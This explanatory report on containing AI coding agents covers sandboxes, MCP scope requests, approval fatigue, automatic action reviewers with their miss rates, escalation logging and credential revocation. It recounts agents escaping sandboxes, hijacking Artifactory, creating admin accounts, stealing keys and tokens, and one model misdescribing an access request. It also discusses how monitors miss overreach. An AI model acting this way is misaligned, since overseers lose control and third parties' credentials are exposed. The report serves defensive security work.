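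The restriction on live pages matters because agents had misused an earlier web service. In May, they used OpenAI's WebCache and users' exposed tokens to create a repository at Hugging Face, then set up a relay there to reach other sites. A service that only returned stored copies would not have passed on those requests.

In August, OpenAI said many of these changes were still under way and gave no results from attempts to break the new design. It plans to have its models attack the research environment regularly, because a change to one system can reopen a gap in another.

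### The cost in usefulness and engineering

Some ordinary tools do not work inside a strict sandbox. Docker fails in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs cannot connect even to an approved site because they ignore the proxy. Some Git operations fail when they need to replace a protected file. Codex protects the whole Git folder, which is simpler and safer, but an agent then cannot commit code without an exception.

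Exceptions to a sandbox can undo much of its protection. Claude Code users can let a tool run outside the sandbox, but the tool then has the user's full access. If it runs a script from the agent's working folder, the agent can edit the script first and so run almost anything. Anthropic recommends instead allowing access to one more folder or site from inside the sandbox, if that is enough to make the tool work.

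Isolation can also reduce interruptions and delays. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents the sandbox as a way to let Claude run commands without a permission prompt for each one. Moving the harness out of the container made Managed Agents faster because Claude no longer had to wait for a container before starting. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%.

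The engineering work is harder to avoid. Someone has to maintain the lists of approved sites, write the broker's rules and update them as tasks change. Ganesan's design also needs services to accept its signed requests, though it builds on standards that many services already use. This work is easiest to justify for agents that run unattended or have access to production systems. A simple container may be enough for a supervised agent that works on a disposable copy of public code and has no credentials within reach.

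### Unknown flaws and independent layers

A capable model may find a flaw that the sandbox's builders don't know about. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that leading models could find and exploit known kinds of weaknesses that testers had planted in SandboxEscapeBench's containers. The July incident is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

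OpenAI replies that no control should count as fully reliable, and that each goal needs several independent ones. Suppose a group of agents has a 1% chance of getting through each of two layers during a test. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that some shared service lets the agents bypass both layers at once. The total becomes

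0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or about 1 in 200

The shared service makes an escape about 51 times as likely. If the service also bypassed a third layer, adding that layer would barely change the probability of an escape, but removing the service would bring it back to 1 in 10,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why OpenAI was right to remove Artifactory as well as add layers.

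Agents can get past independent controls one at a time if they keep what they have gained, so OpenAI is too optimistic in saying that such controls force agents to get past all of them simultaneously. The agent that OpenAI's network controls blocked on 9 July had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. Nobody stopped it, so it could look for another way out, and it found one through Artifactory. Each layer therefore needs an alarm that leads someone to stop the run before the agents get through the next layer.

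## Approving, detecting and withdrawing extra access

An agent with narrow permissions will sometimes need broader ones to finish legitimate work. In many of the recorded incidents, agents that got stuck got that access on their own. If an agent can request access instead, the person responsible for the resource can decide whether to grant it. Someone also has to notice when an agent has taken access without asking, and revoke it.

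### Asking for a missing scope

MCP, the standard that connects many agents to their tools, has a procedure for requests for extra access. learn-traeai's *MCP Security II* illustrates it with a user who has granted an agent a scope for reading notes in a note-taking service, then asks it to delete one.

1. The agent's harness sends the deletion request with its current token.
2. The server refuses. Its reply gives insufficient scope as the reason and names the missing scope, which in this case is permission to delete notes.
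3. The harness asks the user to consent to the additional scope.
4. If the user agrees, the harness goes through a short OAuth authorisation and receives a new token.
5. The harness repeats the original request with the new token.

The agent cannot widen its own token, and the user is asked at the moment when the reason for the request is clearest.

Many tools fall outside this procedure, though. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised in July, makes authorisation optional. Some tool servers exchange text directly with the harness, usually as programs on the same machine, and *Authorization* says these should take their credentials from their environment instead of following this procedure. An agent that uses one of these servers gets whatever access the stored credential allows, without a refusal or a request for consent.

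The agent may also start with too much access. According to spinchange's summary of the rules, a harness first requests the scopes that the server names when it asks for a login, or every scope the server advertises if it names none. The user and the authorisation server are meant to decide which scopes to grant, because a general-purpose harness knows too little about each service to choose. But a user who accepts the whole list at the start will never see the later refusal that would have prompted them to review the agent's access.

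Some software makes it awkward to request more access later. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that it offered no way to consent to a missing scope during a session. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process, which gives people a reason to grant everything at the start.

### What to show the user, and when a grant should end

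A scope's name is a poor basis for consent. For example, permission to delete notes covers every note the user has, even if the task involves only one. The user should see the task, the operation, the note, the account whose authority the agent will use, and when the access will end. If the service cannot issue a token for a single note, the user should be told. The harness or the server should build this description from the actual request, because an agent can misdescribe what it is asking for, as Mythos 5 did to an open-source maintainer.

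A request for extra access should appear next to the task the agent was given. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example in which someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A person who saw only the role's name might have approved it, but the mismatch is obvious to anyone who also sees the original task.

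Even a well-informed approval becomes unreliable with time. WorkOS describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The agent's token includes an administrator scope, which the user granted three hours earlier when connecting the server. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the deletion goes ahead. MCP's procedure covers only missing permissions and gives the server no standard way to require that a person confirm the action when the agent requests it.

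If the grant had covered only the earlier task, the deletion would have required a new request. Limiting grants to one task also stops them from accumulating. An agent that gains one extra scope in each of ten tasks and keeps them all ends up with ten, though no task needed more than one. An expiry time is still necessary in case nobody records that the task has finished, and it also limits how long a thief could use the token.

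### Approval fatigue

Approval requests become less useful as they become more frequent, because people who have to approve many actions gradually stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for an experiment. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

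Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It allowed only six that the testers had refused, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer looking after real customer data might read more carefully. Still, the drop during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

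Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that allow some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules in effect allow any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff let Codex run every command starting with the name of a common programming language. An organisation that wants people to read requests should therefore reserve approval prompts for new grants of access, plans and changes to production.

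### Automatic reviewers

Both companies now let a second model make most of the routine decisions.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default, only the current code repository counts as part of that environment, according to gu-log (2026), and more than 20 rules cover actions such as sending data out, weakening security or bypassing review. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

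OpenAI's auto-review uses a separate agent to decide requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. This reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or refuses the request and gives a reason. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer the other 720 requests. The reviewer approved 713 of them. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

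OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on does not give the agent network access or let it write to more folders. This is a sensible design because a mistaken approval lets one action through but leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged, unless the action itself changes permissions.

The table gives the published error rates, most of which come from the companies themselves. The exception is a separate stress test of auto mode, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises.

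| Reviewer and test | Actions it should have stopped but missed | Acceptable actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode, the 1,053 commands shown to testers | 11% | – |
| Auto mode, Apollo Research's attacks, before and after Anthropic improved it | 12% → 7% | – |
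| Auto mode, separate stress test of 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review, real requests that users had approved | – | At most 0.9% |
| Auto-review, artificial cases of an agent overreaching | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review, artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review, hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% | – |

The 81% comes from a test in which 142 of the 253 actions exceeded what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through. Ordinary sessions contain far fewer such actions, and the testers deliberately varied how much the agent could affect and how risky the setting was, so the result does not show how often auto mode fails in normal use. It does suggest that a reviewer designed mainly to stop serious harm may allow many actions that merely go beyond the task.

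The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The rate partly reflects a tradeoff Anthropic chose. Auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6% of these cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of real tool calls. The full system wrongly blocks far fewer calls but misses more overreaching actions.

Even a low rate of wrong blocks can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 should be stopped. In 10,000 actions, a reviewer with auto mode's March error rates would catch about

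10 × 0.83 ≈ 8

and wrongly block about

9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

About five of every six blocks would then be mistakes. This is tolerable when the agent can find another way to continue, but it would be a serious problem if a person had to investigate each block.

OpenAI's 0.9% is an upper limit on the rate of mistaken refusals because OpenAI counted every refusal of a user-approved request as a mistake. If users approve almost anything, some of those refusals were correct.

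Evidence from real use is more limited. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the difference may not be entirely due to the reviewer.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use hidden instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with auto-review. The difference between the companies is weak evidence about how well their reviewers work, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

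Automatic reviewers would probably have helped in the recorded cases. Anthropic's auto mode did well in the Siren replays, and OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident. But Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes production changes themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review needs other kinds of monitoring alongside it. A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten is much better than a tired person, but it should not be the only safeguard between an agent and an administrator's role, because one mistake there can have lasting effects.

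### Records that reveal escalation

An agent that gains authority usually leaves traces in the systems that manage identities and permissions. In July, an unauthorised account and changed settings showed that agents controlled Artifactory. Unusual identity-related requests triggered the alert of 19 July.

Those cases suggest what an organisation should record and compare with what it expects:

- new accounts, keys and tokens, with the identity that created each one
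- changes to roles and permission lists
- tokens that appear in an unusual place or perform operations their owner never performs
- edits to an agent's settings, tool list or start-up scripts

An agent using a credential it has found is the hardest of these to notice, because the login is valid. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires. A common example is a fake key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. OpenAI is also setting a minimum level of monitoring for identities, networks and administrative changes across its research systems, and adding sensors to individual machines to detect privilege escalation.

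These records are useful only if the agent cannot alter them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Rein argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as other critical security systems.

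Organisations should also keep records for a long time. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

### Alerts that somebody can act on

Detection is often faster than the response. Rein links to an OpenAI case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. In June, responders had correctly traced an alert to a test but let the test continue.

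Each alert needs an owner who can stop the run without first persuading someone else. Staff who are paged at OpenAI can now end the experiment, and they should pause the activity if they have not shown within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The person who responds to an alert may not know which of many runs caused it. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders do not have to find each run separately. It is also defining who can isolate systems and notify affected companies.

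The rule leaves enough time for an agent to do damage. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity, and the responders then have another 30 minutes to clear it. The agents that took over Artifactory in June created their own administrator accounts in less time than that, and a pause alone would not have removed those accounts.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

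Companies publish limited evidence about how well their internal monitoring works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes systems that review agents' activity afterwards, as well as sandboxes, code review and classifiers that can block actions. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had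 withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This criticism is significant because more capable models would remove the main reason for METR's reassurance. But readers cannot check the withheld examples, and the review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which affected the conclusions.

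Anthropic's closest thing to a public reply came on 15 October, five days before the review, when it announced that six METR staff members would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic will have no veto over what they publish about its risks. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this access. The access should let METR examine the monitoring directly, but it does not answer the criticism that the monitoring is weak.

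### Withdrawing access

Responders who discover an escalation need to work in a particular order, because an agent that is still running can undo their work.

Responders should first stop the run and any others that share its credentials or messages. Some can be missed. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Responders should also preserve evidence at this stage. OpenAI kept a copy of Artifactory's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July.

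Next, they should revoke the agent's tokens, including any refresh tokens that could produce new ones. They can then remove the accounts, keys and permissions that the agent created and reverse its changes to existing roles. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed the administrator accounts and message repositories and shut down six programs that agents had started in its cluster.

After that, somebody has to replace every secret the agent could have read. It is safer to include secrets that the logs don't show it reading, because the logs may be incomplete and a copied password works until it is replaced. Responders who replace secrets while the agent still has access may give it the new ones. Some secrets may belong to other organisations, which have to replace their own, as Hugging Face did.

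Finally, they should rebuild anything the agent could have changed, using copies it could not reach. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage.

Revoking only the agent's original credential would have achieved very little in OpenAI's July incident. Each row of the table shows something agents gained and what was needed to remove it.

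| What the agents had | Would revoking the original login remove it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The shared Artifactory login | Yes | Revoking it |
| Administrator accounts they had created | No | Deleting the accounts |
| Plugins that ran their commands | No | Rebuilding the service |
| Artifactory's signing key | No, because it can produce new administrator tokens | Replacing the key and rejecting tokens signed with the old one |
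| Hugging Face users' credentials | No | Revoking them at Hugging Face |
| A replaced software image in the cache | No | Deleting it and restoring a trusted copy |

The original credential is one way to use the permissions in a row of the access matrix. By the time anyone revokes it, the agent may have added rows, copied the credentials for other rows and changed the access rules.

Other agents could still use the signing key six days after its theft, because the first agents had stored it with the material needed to decrypt it and with code for making tokens. A clean-up therefore has to cover notes, caches and shared folders as well as accounts.

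Restarting an agent needs separate approval. In July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests too early. It now decides whether to resume each workload separately and limits each workload's environment, network access and prompts. Before approving a restart, the person responsible should at least confirm that the old credentials no longer work, that the agent's accounts are gone and that the route it used is closed.
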